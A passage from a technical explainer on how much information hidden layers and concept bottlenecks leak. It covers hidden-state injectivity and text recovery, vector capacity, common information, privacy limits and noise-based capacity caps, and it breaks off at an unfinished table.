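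2. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two texts. If they differ in the last token, the weights can make the last state depend on that token and its position alone. If they differ earlier, the weights can make the model copy the first differing token into the last state.
3. Models start with random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and these have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. A model accepts only finitely many texts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.
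4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but, apart from exceptions with no volume, cannot flatten it. After any finite number of steps, the weights therefore still have zero probability of being in the collision set.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function such as tanh or GELU, random starting weights with a continuous distribution, and finitely many training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the model's values are exact real numbers. Someone can still build in collisions, for instance by giving two tokens identical vectors, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that rounding can also create them.

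The same difficulty arises in a narrower layer, even one that passes on a single number. Suppose that number is a weighted sum of the values in the last state. For any two different states, the weights that make their sums equal form a set with zero volume. If the weights are drawn at random, the number is therefore almost surely different for every text the model accepts.

The researchers also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web pages and collections, and computer code, and compared the last states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. No two states were the same at any layer. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model,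 again without finding a collision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions in its own sets of texts, even when the states were rounded to eight bits per value.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to output probabilities, so the differences also remain in the model's predictions.

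### Recovering the text

If every text has its own hidden states, those states determine the text. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this to recover a text from the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of one layer. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and repeats the process for each later position. A text of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most T × V attempts, and gradients help the algorithm try likely tokens first.

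On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, a language model, in 28 seconds per text on average. Trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes. When the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and another model were rounded to four bits, SIPIT recovered every token after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a slower method on GPT-2. At each position, the method searches for a vector that reproduces the state, then looks for the real tokens nearest to that vector. It exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts when it checked up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps, this rose to 97.5%. Most errors were near misses involving common function words. SIPIT recovered all 100 texts used to compare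 the two methods and was at least 27 times faster per token.

Both methods use one state per token, so neither extracts a whole text from a single vector. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem of efficiently recovering the text from that state to future work.

### Distinct is not the same as distinguishable

Two states can differ so little that a tiny error hides the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still works if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that different next tokens would produce. Larger errors can make it choose the wrong token.

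The distances between states in Llama-3.1-8B show how much noise can matter. Without noise, an observer can always tell two different states apart. Suppose instead that two texts are equally likely and the observer sees one of their states with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each value. The smallest distance found in the first layer is 0.001, and at that distance the best possible guess is right 50.2% of the time. The smallest distance found in the last layer is 0.620, and there the best possible guess is right 99.9% of the time.

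In a network with noise, mutual information reflects these distances. Goldfeld and colleagues describe it as roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable despite the noise. In one of their examples, a single tanh unit has four possible inputs, three from one class and one from the other. If the inputs are equally likely and the noise is too weak to confuse them, the output carries 2 bits. As training pushes the three inputs of the first class together, the noise makes them harder to tell apart, and the information falls towards 0.81 bits, the entropy of the class. Without noise, it would stay at 2 bits as long as the four outputs differed at all.

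Adding noise to the network itself makes the bottleneck's rate finite, and training can then reduce that rate. Goldfeld and colleagues found that a small amount of noise barely affected the accuracy of a digit classifier. If a researcher assumes noise only for a calculation, it doesn't limit what the bottleneck can carry, because the later layers still receive the exact values.

The distance between a layer's states does not by itself determine how much the layer can carry. Multiplying all of a layer's values by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the layer's states are then 1,000 times further apart, so the same noise hides much less. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that give identical outputs but have different mutual information when noise of a fixed size is assumed.

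### Dimensions times bits

Computers do not store exact real numbers. If each of d values takes up b bits, the layer has at most 2^(d × b) different states, so

I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ d × b.

This ceiling holds for any weights, inputs and training method. It also limits what the injectivity theorem can mean in practice. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 values of 16 bits each, so its ceiling is 65,536 bits. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so specifying one token takes up to 17 bits, and there are more possible texts of 3,863 tokens than possible states. The model accepts much longer texts than that, so some texts must share a last state. A search through 100,000 texts has little chance of finding such a pair, because telling that many texts apart takes only 17 of the 65,536 bits.

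The ceiling is a very loose bound on leakage. A concept layer of 112 values at 32 bits each could carry 3,584 bits, but the bird labels can account for at most 7.6 of them. Even one 16-bit value has more than enough settings to give each of the 11,788 bird photographs a different one.

Lowering precision doesn't necessarily limit how much a wide layer can carry. Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each hidden unit's outputs in a digit classifier into two bins, negative and positive. The hidden layers still carried close to the maximum of 13.3 bits about the 10,000 test images, so nearly every image had its own pattern of negative and positive values.

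### 1,568 tokens in one vector

A network may be unable to use most of the bits that its memory format allows. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much information a language model can extract from one vector. They kept the model's weights fixed and placed a separate adjustable vector in front of each text. They used gradient descent to adjust that vector until the model predicted the text's tokens as well as it could.

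With the right vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced book passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of tokens correct. The model predicted each token after seeing the correct earlier ones, so a mistake did not affect later predictions.

Some of those tokens would have been easy to guess without the vector, so the researchers also measured information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about the text. The gain averaged 4,866 bits for the book passages, with a standard deviation of 547. That average is about 7% of the 65,536-bit ceiling, or 1.2 bits for each of the vector's 4,096 values.

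The limit seems to depend on bits rather than tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce at most 792 tokens of random words, which a model cannot easily predict. That is about half as many as before, but the information gain was nearly the same, at 4,541 bits. The gain was also similar for fan fiction published after the model's release, so memorising books does not explain the result.

The amount also depends on the model reading the vector, as two models with vectors of the same width show. (Pythia is an older family of language models.)

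| Model | Values in the vector | Ceiling at 16 bits each | Longest book passage | Information gain | Gain per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 160 tokens | 793 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 32,768 bits | 512 tokens | 2,120 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 bits | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits | 1.2 bits |

Using more vectors increased the amount almost in proportion. With 16 of them, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

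These figures show how much a vector can hold, which may be far more than a trained network would put in it. In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder has to compute the layer's values from the input in a single pass. Kuratov and colleagues instead ran a separate search for each text, which took far more computation. They note that trained encoders usually compress text without loss by a factor of only about ten. They also fed their vectors in at the model's input, whereas a concept layer sits later in the network.

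A guarantee still has to account for the slow search, because capacity allows for every possible encoder and the search is one of them. A bound for a bottleneck of this width, read by this model, would therefore have to allow for thousands of bits, even if no trained encoder had yet come close to using them.

Ten yes-or-no labels have an entropy of at most 10 bits, which they reach only if each label is independent of the others and applies to half of all inputs. The single vector for Llama-3.1-8B carried nearly 500 times that maximum. If each label applied to a tenth of inputs, their entropy would be at most 4.7 bits, and the vector would have carried about 1,000 times that.

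A concept layer with ten soft values is much narrower than that vector, but at 16 bits per value it can still carry up to 160 bits. That leaves at least 150 bits for information that the labels do not contain. At the 1.2 bits per value measured for Llama-3.1-8B, the layer would carry 12 bits, 2 more than the 10 needed for ten evenly split labels. But that rate is an average over 4,096 values read by one model, and the experiment does not show that it limits ten values read by another network.

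## Can leakage be zero when labels are uncertain or predicted with errors?

Limiting the bottleneck's capacity sets a maximum on leakage but cannot show that it is exactly zero. Whether it is zero depends on how closely the photograph and its labels are related.

In the most favourable case, the photograph fully determines every label and the encoder never makes a mistake. The layer can then pass on the labels as hard values. This makes it both sufficient and leak-free, like the layer in the artificial world that passed on only the wing and beak.

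Real data rarely meet both conditions. Koh and colleagues' species-wide bird labels come close to meeting the first, because every bird of a species has the same labels and a photograph that identifies the species therefore determines them. The annotators' original records are less predictable. The second condition fails even with the species-wide labels, because the encoders got about 3% of the concepts wrong.

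### Probabilities reveal more than labels

When a photograph x doesn't determine its label, we can infer at most a probability p(c|x) for each possible label c. A sufficient bottleneck must contain all of these probabilities, which can be proved in two steps.

1. Sufficiency means that the photograph adds nothing about the label for someone who has Z, so p(c|x,z) = p(c|z).
2. The network computes Z from the photograph, so Z adds nothing about the label for someone who has the photograph, and p(c|x,z) = p(c|x).

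Together these give p(c|x) = p(c|z), so anyone who has Z can work out the label probabilities. Those probabilities are also sufficient by themselves, so they are the minimal sufficient summary of the photograph. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, use the same fact in a study of private data. The list of conditional probabilities has the lowest entropy of all functions of the data that keep all the information about a second variable. Its entropy is lower than that of the data only if at least two inputs have identical probabilities. If every photograph gives slightly different odds of a striped wing, even the smallest sufficient summary identifies the photograph.

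Suppose four kinds of photograph are equally common, and annotators call the wing striped with probability 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the kind. The table compares three ways of passing on the concept, with values in bits.

| The layer passes on | Rate | Labelled rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the probability | 2.00 | 0.28 | 1.72 |
| the probability rounded to 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
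| a random 0 or 1 drawn with that probability | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The first layer is sufficient and minimal, yet six-sevenths of the information it carries is leakage. Better training would not reduce this leakage, because cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities. The other two layers leak less, but they lose label information.

A designer could avoid the problem by redefining the label as the probability, such as the share of a large panel that would call the wing striped. The photograph would then determine the label, so passing the label on would leak nothing. But the label would now have four possible values instead of two, and the other information in the table would count as labelled only because of the new definition.

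### One ambiguous photograph

A layer could aim lower and pass on only some of what the photograph reveals about the label. To be leak-free, it would still have to satisfy the condition

p(z|x) = p(z|c)

for every photograph x and label c that can occur together.

Suppose there are three photographs of wings. Annotators always label the first striped and the third unstriped, but they might give the second either label. For leakage to be zero, the first and second must produce the same distribution of Z, because both can occur with "striped". The second and third must also produce the same distribution, because both can occur with "unstriped". All three therefore produce the same distribution, so the layer transmits nothing, even though the label always separates the first photograph from the third.

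The same argument works for any number of photographs and labels. Suppose we draw a line between each photograph and every set of labels it could receive. Photographs and sets of labels that are linked, directly or through a chain of lines, form a group, and everything in a group must give Z the same distribution. The layer can therefore reveal only which group a photograph belongs to. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) calls the identity of this group the common part of the two variables. Someone can work it out without error from either the photograph or the labels alone.

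If the label is a single yes-or-no answer, one photograph that could receive either answer joins everything into one group, even if millions of others are clear-cut. There is then no common part, so a leak-free bottleneck carries 0 bits.

Information theorists call this the double Markov property. Hayashi and Zhao (2026) prove the classical version, including for real-valued variables, in *Double Markovity for quantum systems*. In the terms used here, they group photographs that give Z the same distribution, and group labels in the same way. Since the network computes Z from the photograph and Z leaks nothing beyond the labels, the photograph's group matches its labels' group with probability one, and Z depends on the photograph and its labels only through that group.

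Adding noise does not avoid the result, because the proof already allows Z to be random. Encoding many photographs at once does not help either. If chains link all the individual photographs, then changing the photographs in a batch one at a time links any batch to any other.

### What the photograph and labels share without error

Gács and Körner (1973), in *Common Information Is Far Less Than Mutual Information*, introduced the quantity that limits a leak-free layer. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, define it as the highest entropy of any variable W that one can compute from either side alone. For a photograph and its labels, this is

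K(X;C) = max H(W), where W = f(X) = g(C).

It can never exceed I(X;C), and it equals I(X;C) only if the common part accounts for all the dependence between the two variables.

In the artificial world of sixteen photographs, suppose that annotators get one wing label in ten wrong at random but always get the beak right. The labels then carry 0.53 bits about the wing and 1 bit about the beak. A leak-free layer can pass on the 1 bit about the beak but none of the 0.53 bits about the wing.

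When labels are uncertain, a leak-free layer can sometimes still transmit a coarser version of the concept. Suppose half of the birds have white bellies, a quarter have red ones and a quarter have rufous ones. Annotators never confuse white with the other colours, but they swap red and rufous 10% of the time. The labels carry about 1.27 bits about the true colour. A leak-free layer can transmit 1 bit, which distinguishes white from reddish (red or rufous). Karakasis and Saad give a similar example of two traffic cameras with different sets of labels. The only thing the cameras always agree on might be whether an object is a light vehicle, a heavy vehicle or a person.

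Most continuous measurements have no such shared part. If two Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.99, each carries 2.8 bits about the other, but their common information is zero, as it is for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

Karakasis and Saad describe Witsenhausen's later test for whether a common part exists. The test looks for a function of the photograph and a function of the labels that are as strongly correlated as possible. If the labels have finitely many values, a common part exists exactly when this maximal correlation is 1. For a fair bit whose label is wrong 10% of the time, the maximal correlation is 0.8. A finite sample generally cannot show that the correlation is exactly 1 rather than 0.9999, so data alone cannot establish that a useful leak-free layer exists.

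Common information can also change abruptly. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes a case in which it is 1 bit when two variables always agree but zero if they have any chance of disagreeing, even though variables that rarely disagree still have a lot in common in the ordinary sense. Exactly zero leakage is therefore a very demanding standard, and we can infer little from it about how much a nearly certain label would have to leak.

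Salamatian and colleagues, as described by Karakasis and Saad, relax the standard by accepting any function f(X) for which H(f(X)|C) is at most δ. For a layer without noise, this permits up to δ bits of leakage. Kleinman and colleagues instead replace the shared function with a random variable that has the same distribution given X or given C. Here that is again the condition p(z|x) = p(z|c), so it allows no more information through than the common part does.

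### How much each labelled bit must leak

Suppose a photograph shows either a striped or an unstriped wing with equal probability, and the label is wrong 10% of the time. A layer that transmits only whether the wing is striped has a rate of 1 bit. Its labelled rate is 0.531 bits, the same as for the detector that was right 90% of the time. The remaining 0.469 bits are leakage, because someone who already knows the label can still learn from the layer whether the label is correct.

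The designer could add noise by flipping the layer's output at random. This reduces the leakage, but it also reduces the label information. The strong data-processing inequality limits how favourable the exchange can be. The ordinary data-processing inequality states that Z cannot carry more information about the label than about the photograph. The stronger version states that it must carry less by at least a fixed factor:

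I(Z;C) ≤ η I(X;Z).

Here η is the largest value that the ratio I(Z;C) / I(X;Z) can approach with any encoder and any noise. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) gives η = (1 − 2δ)² for a bit that flips with probability δ. With δ = 0.1, this is 0.8² = 0.64, and the results collected in the paper show that this value is exact for a fair bit.

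Because leakage is the rate minus the labelled rate, the inequality becomes a lower bound on leakage:

I(X;Z|C) ≥ (1/η − 1) I(Z;C).

For η = 0.64, the factor in brackets is 0.5625, so every labelled bit comes with at least 0.5625 bits of leakage. The table shows the effect of flipping the output more often.

| Random flips | Rate | Labelled rate | Leakage | Leakage per labelled bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
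| 0% | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.883 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0.660 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.579 |
| 45% | 0.0072 | 0.0046 | 0.0026 | 0.563 |

Flipping the output 30% of the time removes more than 90% of the leakage but also 86% of the label information. The last column approaches 0.5625 only as the total information the layer transmits approaches zero.

The factor is squared because the information a very weak signal carries about a variable is roughly proportional to the square of its correlation with that variable. If Z has a correlation of 0.1 with the true wing, it has a correlation of 0.08 with the label, so it carries roughly 0.64 times as much information about the label as about the true wing.

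The cost falls quickly as the labels become more reliable:

| Label disagrees with the photograph | Least possible leakage per labelled bit | Leakage per labelled bit with no added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 0.041 | 0.088 |
| 5% | 0.235 | 0.401 |
| 10% | 0.563 | 0.883 |
| 20% | 1.778 | 2.596 |

The common information is zero in all five rows, so in each case a layer with exactly zero leakage transmits nothing. But when only one label in a thousand is wrong, a layer allowed to leak 0.012 bits can transmit almost all of the label. The impossibility result therefore matters most for concepts that annotators often disagree about.

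Polyanskiy and Wu trace both the inequality and the condition for η to be below 1 to Ahlswede and Gacs (1976), *Spreading of Sets in Product Spaces and Hypercontraction of the Markov Operator*. For variables with finitely many values, η is below 1 exactly when chains of possible pairs link every photograph to every label, which is also when there is no common part. So whenever a leak-free layer cannot transmit anything, leakage per labelled bit has a minimum above zero that adding noise cannot reduce.

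Calculating η can be harder when the errors are not symmetric. Erkip and Cover claimed that η always equals the squared maximal correlation. Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues (2013) disproved this in *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality*, using a fair bit that sometimes goes missing, more often when it has one value than the other. The squared maximal correlation was 0.6, but η was about 0.632. If the surviving bit were the label, the minimum leakage would be about 0.584 bits per labelled bit, not the 0.667 that the mistaken formula gives. For the fair bit with symmetric errors, η and the squared maximal correlation are both 0.64.

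### Mistakes that depend on the photograph

The encoder can leak even when the labels are certain. Suppose half of the birds have striped wings, the photograph always determines which, and a hard encoder is right 96% of the time for both kinds. The encoder adds no noise, so the photograph fixes its output and H(Z|X,C) is zero. Its leakage is therefore

I(X;Z|C) = H(Z|C) = −0.04 log₂ 0.04 − 0.96 log₂ 0.96 ≈ 0.24 bits.

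The other 0.76 bits of its output are label information.

Those 0.24 bits are information about which photographs the encoder gets wrong. To someone who already knows that the wing is striped, a correct output conveys only 0.06 bits because it is expected. A wrong output conveys 4.6 bits because it narrows the possibilities to the 4% of striped wings that the encoder gets wrong.

Leakage also depends on which wings the encoder misreads, so accuracy alone does not determine it. If the encoder misreads 8% of striped wings and no unstriped ones, its accuracy is still 96%, but the leakage is 0.20 bits.

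Mistakes would leak nothing if they were independent of the photograph given the label, as they would be if a perfect encoder's output were flipped at random. But if an imperfect encoder's output is flipped at random, the result still depends on the encoder's original mistakes. The hard prediction is then like the fair bit in the previous example, and the true label disagrees with it 4% of the time. The strong data-processing inequality implies that anything computed from that prediction alone leaks at least 1/0.92² − 1, or about 0.18, bits per labelled bit.

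If the photograph determines the label, a more accurate encoder can in principle reduce leakage to zero. But some leakage remains when annotators would disagree about the same photograph, even with a perfect predictor of their labels, so this source of leakage needs a different remedy.

When a layer has many concepts, it can often get at least one wrong even if the error rate for each is small. Havasi and colleagues' best hard encoder got all 112 bird concepts right for 81.4% of photographs. If a layer without noise had this success rate for every species, someone who knew the labels could tell whether it had made any mistake, which alone would give them 0.69 bits of information beyond the labels. Seeing which concepts were wrong could reveal more.

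### Hiding one attribute instead of everything

Zero leakage is hard to achieve because it requires hiding every detail of the photograph that the labels don't determine. A designer may care about only one of these details. In the example of the 10% label error, suppose half the photographs have water in the background, independently of the wing. Passing on the wing leaks 0.469 bits, but none of that information is about the water.

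It can even be possible to hide an attribute that is correlated with every part of the data. Researchers who study private data speak of perfect privacy when the output is independent of a private attribute S but still reveals something about the data:

I(S;Z) = 0 and I(X;Z) > 0.

Rassouli and Gündüz give the exact condition for variables with finitely many values. For each possible photograph, the probabilities of the attribute's values form a column of numbers. Perfect privacy is possible if and only if these columns are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero. They always are when there are more possible photographs than attribute values. But *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) shows that if the data and the attribute each have only two values and are correlated, no information can be transmitted with perfect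 privacy.

*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) provides a recipe for building such an output.

1. Give each photograph a score f(x) that averages zero among the photographs with each value of the attribute.
2. Output 1 with probability ½ + εf(x) and 0 otherwise, where ε is small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1.

The output is then 1 exactly half the time for every value of the attribute, so it reveals nothing about the attribute, though it still depends on the photograph.

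The four probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 also illustrate the difference between the two aims if, this time, they are the chances that each kind of photograph has water in the background. If the first and last kinds have a score of +1, the middle two have −1, and ε is ½, the output reveals whether a photograph belongs to the outer or middle pair. The average chance of water is 50% in both pairs, so the output carries 1 bit about the photograph and none about the water. Rassouli and Gündüz show how to find the best possible output with a linear program, and for these numbers it carries about 1.17 bits. In their own example, the data have 1.75 bits of entropy, and about 0.9 bits can pass without revealing anything about a yes-or-no attribute.

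When the same four numbers were the probabilities of a label, a leak-free layer could carry no information. The condition for perfect privacy helps to explain why. Zero leakage requires Z to be independent of the photograph among all photographs with the same label, so the photograph itself takes the place of the private attribute. Each photograph's column then has a 1 in its own row and zeros elsewhere, and such columns are always linearly independent. Z therefore cannot carry information that distinguishes between photographs that can share a label, and chains of shared labels extend this to all the photographs.

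If the attribute is correlated with the label, passing on the label also reveals something about the attribute. The natural requirement is then I(S;Z|C) = 0, meaning that the layer reveals nothing about the attribute beyond what the label does. The recipe extends to this case. With a yes-or-no attribute and a yes-or-no label, the designer needs scores whose average depends on the label but not on the attribute. Finding them means solving four linear equations, one for each combination of attribute and label. A solution exists whenever the distributions of photographs for the four combinations are linearly independent. The layer can then carry some label information while meeting the requirement, even if every photograph could receive either label. But ε may have to be very small, and then little label information gets through.

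This narrower guarantee depends on knowing the probabilities exactly. If the last kind of photograph had water 80% of the time instead of 90%, the average for the outer pair would be 45%, and the output would contain about 0.002 bits of information about the water. The condition for finite variables also need not carry over to infinite ones. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that perfect privacy is impossible for two correlated Gaussian variables if the encoder receives only the data, but possible if it also receives the private variable.

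An output that hides an attribute by itself may also reveal it when combined with other information. In the example of the four kinds of photograph, suppose an observer already knows that water is more likely than not. Only the last two kinds remain, so if the observer then learns which pair the photograph belongs to, the chance of water becomes 90% for the outer pair or 60% for the middle pair.

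## How much noise or compression would cap leakage?

Even when leakage cannot be zero, a designer may be able to guarantee that it stays below a stated number of bits. The rate is the labelled rate plus the leakage, and it can never exceed the layer's capacity, so

I(X;Z|C) ≤ capacity − I(Z;C).

Capacity depends only on the layer's design, so this bound holds for every encoder, including one trained to leak as much as possible. The labelled rate has to be measured. Without that measurement, the capacity alone is still a valid cap on leakage.

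### A coordinate with Gaussian noise

An unrounded value without noise has unlimited capacity. Suppose the encoder computes a number U from the photograph and the network adds Gaussian noise N with mean zero, so the next layer receives Z = U + N. The signal power P is the average of U², and the noise power σ² is the average of N². We can derive the capacity in three steps using differential entropy h, the version of entropy for continuous variables.

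1. For someone who has the photograph, only the noise is uncertain, so h(Z|X) = h(N) = ½ log₂(2πeσ²).
2. The noise is independent of the signal, so the average of Z² is P + σ². Among variables with a given average square, a Gaussian with mean zero has the highest differential entropy, so h(Z) ≤ ½ log₂(2πe(P + σ²)).
3. The mutual information is h(Z) − h(Z|X). Subtracting gives

I(X;Z) ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²).

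An encoder reaches this limit only if its outputs are Gaussian. A signal-to-noise ratio P/σ² of 1 allows half a bit, 3 allows 1 bit, 15 allows 2 bits and 63 allows 3 bits, so each further bit takes roughly four times the signal power.

*Lecture 14* (Tse, 2017) derives the same formula by counting. Over n uses of the coordinate, noise spreads each possible signal over a ball of radius about √(nσ²), and everything the next layer can receive lies in a ball of radius about √(n(P + σ²)). At most (1 + P/σ²)^(n/2) of the small balls fit in the large one without overlapping. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives the number of bits per use.

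The formula is a cap only for Gaussian noise. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channels with input constraints. Gaussian channels* explains that Gaussian noise leaves the least capacity of any noise with the same variance. Uniform noise can leave up to 0.25 bits more. Noise that takes only discrete values does not limit capacity. If the network randomly adds 1 or −1, the digits after the decimal point pass through unchanged, so an encoder could hide a whole photograph in them.

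### Noise needs a limit on the signal

Without a limit on signal power, the capacity is infinite however strong the noise is. As Tse points out, an encoder could choose output levels so far apart that noise almost never causes one to be mistaken for another. A neural network can do this by increasing its weights. Multiplying the activations by 1,000 raises the capacity of a coordinate with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 from 1 bit to 10.8 bits. Training may well make the activations larger, because the noise then does less harm to the predictions.

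Foggo and Yu (2020), in *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures*, calculate the effect of limiting the weights instead. For a linear layer with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise, they derive the highest rate that any weights can achieve if the sum of their squares is at most F. With ten outputs, at least ten independent inputs of variance 1, and noise of variance 1, it is

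5 log₂(1 + F/10) bits.

A limit of F = 30 therefore allows 10 bits, and F = 3,000 allows 41 bits. In a network with several layers, the narrowest layer affects the maximum most. A limit on the weights controls the signal only if the inputs stay within their usual range, so an unusually bright photograph could produce a stronger signal than the calculation assumes.

Clipping each value to between −A and A is safer because it keeps the signal power at or below A² for every input. The capacity is then somewhat lower than the formula gives, so the formula remains a valid cap. A training penalty on large activations is weaker because it makes them less common on the training data but does not rule them out.

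The cap also covers only a single pass. If someone runs the same photograph through the network 100 times with fresh noise and averages the results, the noise power falls by a factor of 100. The coordinate with a ratio of 3 then has a ratio of 300 and can carry 4.1 bits. A guarantee must therefore limit the number of runs or fix the noise for each photograph.

### From one coordinate to a vector

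If each coordinate has its own independent noise, the layer's rate is at most the sum of the individual limits. For d coordinates with noise power σ² each, and an average signal power of P per coordinate, the capacity is

(d/2) log₂(1 + P/σ²).

A layer of 112 coordinates with a ratio of 3 can thus carry 112 bits, the same as 112 noiseless yes-or-no values.

An encoder may divide its signal power unevenly among coordinates. When all coordinates are equally noisy, an even division gives the highest rate, so the formula's limit holds for any division. When their noise levels differ, water-filling achieves the highest rate by giving more power to the less noisy coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have noise powers of 1 and 4 and share a total signal power of 5. Dividing the power evenly gives a limit of 1.25 bits. Water-filling assigns 4 to the first coordinate and 1 to the second, which allows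 1.32 bits, so a cap calculated from an even division would be too low.

Trained networks often carry less information than these sums, because their units duplicate one another. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) model a layer as a set of noisy Gaussian channels and attribute part of the diminishing return from extra neurons to this redundancy. But a guarantee can't rely on redundancy, because a different encoder might not have it.

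Redundancy among the labels loosens the cap. If a designer gives each of the 112 bird coordinates just enough capacity for its own attribute, the layer can carry about 53 bits. The labels use at most 7.6 of those bits, which leaves at least 45 available for leakage.

### A cap does not choose which bits pass

Noise affects label information and other information alike. Suppose a coordinate has unit noise and a signal power of 9. An encoder that passes on only whether the wing is striped could send +3 for striped and −3 for unstriped. Another encoder with the same average power could use the sign for the wing and the size of the number for the background, sending ±4.02 when there is water and ±1.34 when there is not. If all four combinations are equally common, the second encoder's coordinate carries 0.84 bits about the wing and 0.69 bits about the water. Reading only the sign would still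 identify the wing correctly 95.5% of the time.

The bound on leakage is zero only when label information fills the layer's entire capacity. If the layer must also transmit the labels completely, its capacity must equal their entropy. A lower capacity would lose some label information, and with a higher one the bound would no longer rule out leakage.

Gaussian noise can never quite meet this condition. Filling the capacity requires Gaussian outputs, which can take any value on a continuous range. A leak-free encoder with this noise must send the same value for all photographs with the same labels. There are finitely many label combinations, so the encoder sends finitely many values and its rate stays below capacity. Its leakage is zero, but the bound stays above zero and so cannot prove it.

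A cap above the label entropy can still rule out some kinds of leakage. Reliably identifying one photograph among the 11,788 in the bird data takes about 13.5 bits, so a layer capped at 10 bits can't reliably identify every photograph. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) reports a similar threshold in simplified image generators. These models compute each pixel from a patch of a noisy image by inferring which training image the patch came from. They reproduce their training images when the information available to each pixel exceeds the logarithm of the number of training images, and produce new images when it is lower. Adding noise or using smaller patches moves a model below the threshold.

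### One label in one coordinate

A one-bit cap requires a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. Suppose the label is balanced, the photograph determines it, and a perfect encoder sends one of two levels, +√3 or −√3, with unit noise. The natural way to read the label is to check whether the result is positive. This fails whenever the noise pushes the value across zero, which happens with probability

Q(√3) ≈ 0.042,

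where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The capacity is thus a full bit, but the reader gets a one-bit label wrong about 4% of the time. No other choice of two signals with the same average power does better, according to *Communicating One Bit over a Delay Constrained Gaussian MIMO Channel with Feedback* (2016), which gives Q(√S) as the lowest possible error for one bit sent without feedback at a signal-to-noise ratio of S.

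A designer can reduce errors by moving the levels further apart. At +3 and −3, the targets that Almudévar and colleagues use, the error falls to about 0.1%. But this also raises the signal power to 9 and the capacity to ½ log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits. The table gives the bound for three ratios. The labelled rate is the information in the noisy number before rounding.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Capacity | Reading errors | Labelled rate | Most leakage the bound allows |
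|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 16% | 0.486 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 3 | 1.00 bits | 4.2% | 0.845 bits | 0.155 bits |
| 9 | 1.66 bits | 0.13% | 0.994 bits | 0.667 bits |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the bound proves that the coordinate transmits almost nothing but the label, provided someone has confirmed that the label accounts for 0.486 bits. However, one in six readings of the label is wrong. At a ratio of 9, the label is nearly always read correctly, but the coordinate could also carry up to two-thirds of a bit of other information.

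These figures depend on measuring the labelled rate accurately. If a designer knows only how often the rounded reading is correct, the guaranteed labelled rate is lower. For a balanced label with a 4.2% error rate for each label value, the guaranteed rate is 0.75 bits, which raises the bound on leakage at a ratio of 3 from 0.155 to 0.25 bits.

### Ten labels in 4,096 coordinates

Ten independent, balanced labels have an entropy of 10 bits. Suppose a designer wants to cap a vector of 4,096 values, the width of a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, at exactly that amount. Setting the vector capacity to 10 gives

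P/σ² = 2^(20/4,096) − 1 ≈ 0.0034,

or one part in 295. The standard deviation of the noise must therefore be about 17 times that of the signal in every coordinate.

The simplest way to send the labels is to repeat each one across its own set of about 410 coordinates and add up the results. Each sum has a signal-to-noise ratio of 410 × 0.0034, or about 1.39, so each label is misread with probability Q(√1.39), or about 12%. All ten labels are read correctly only 28% of the time.

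A narrower layer with the same cap does much better. Ten coordinates, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, also have a total capacity of 10 bits.

| Layer capped at 10 bits | Noise relative to signal | Errors per label | All ten labels right | Labelled rate | Most leakage the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
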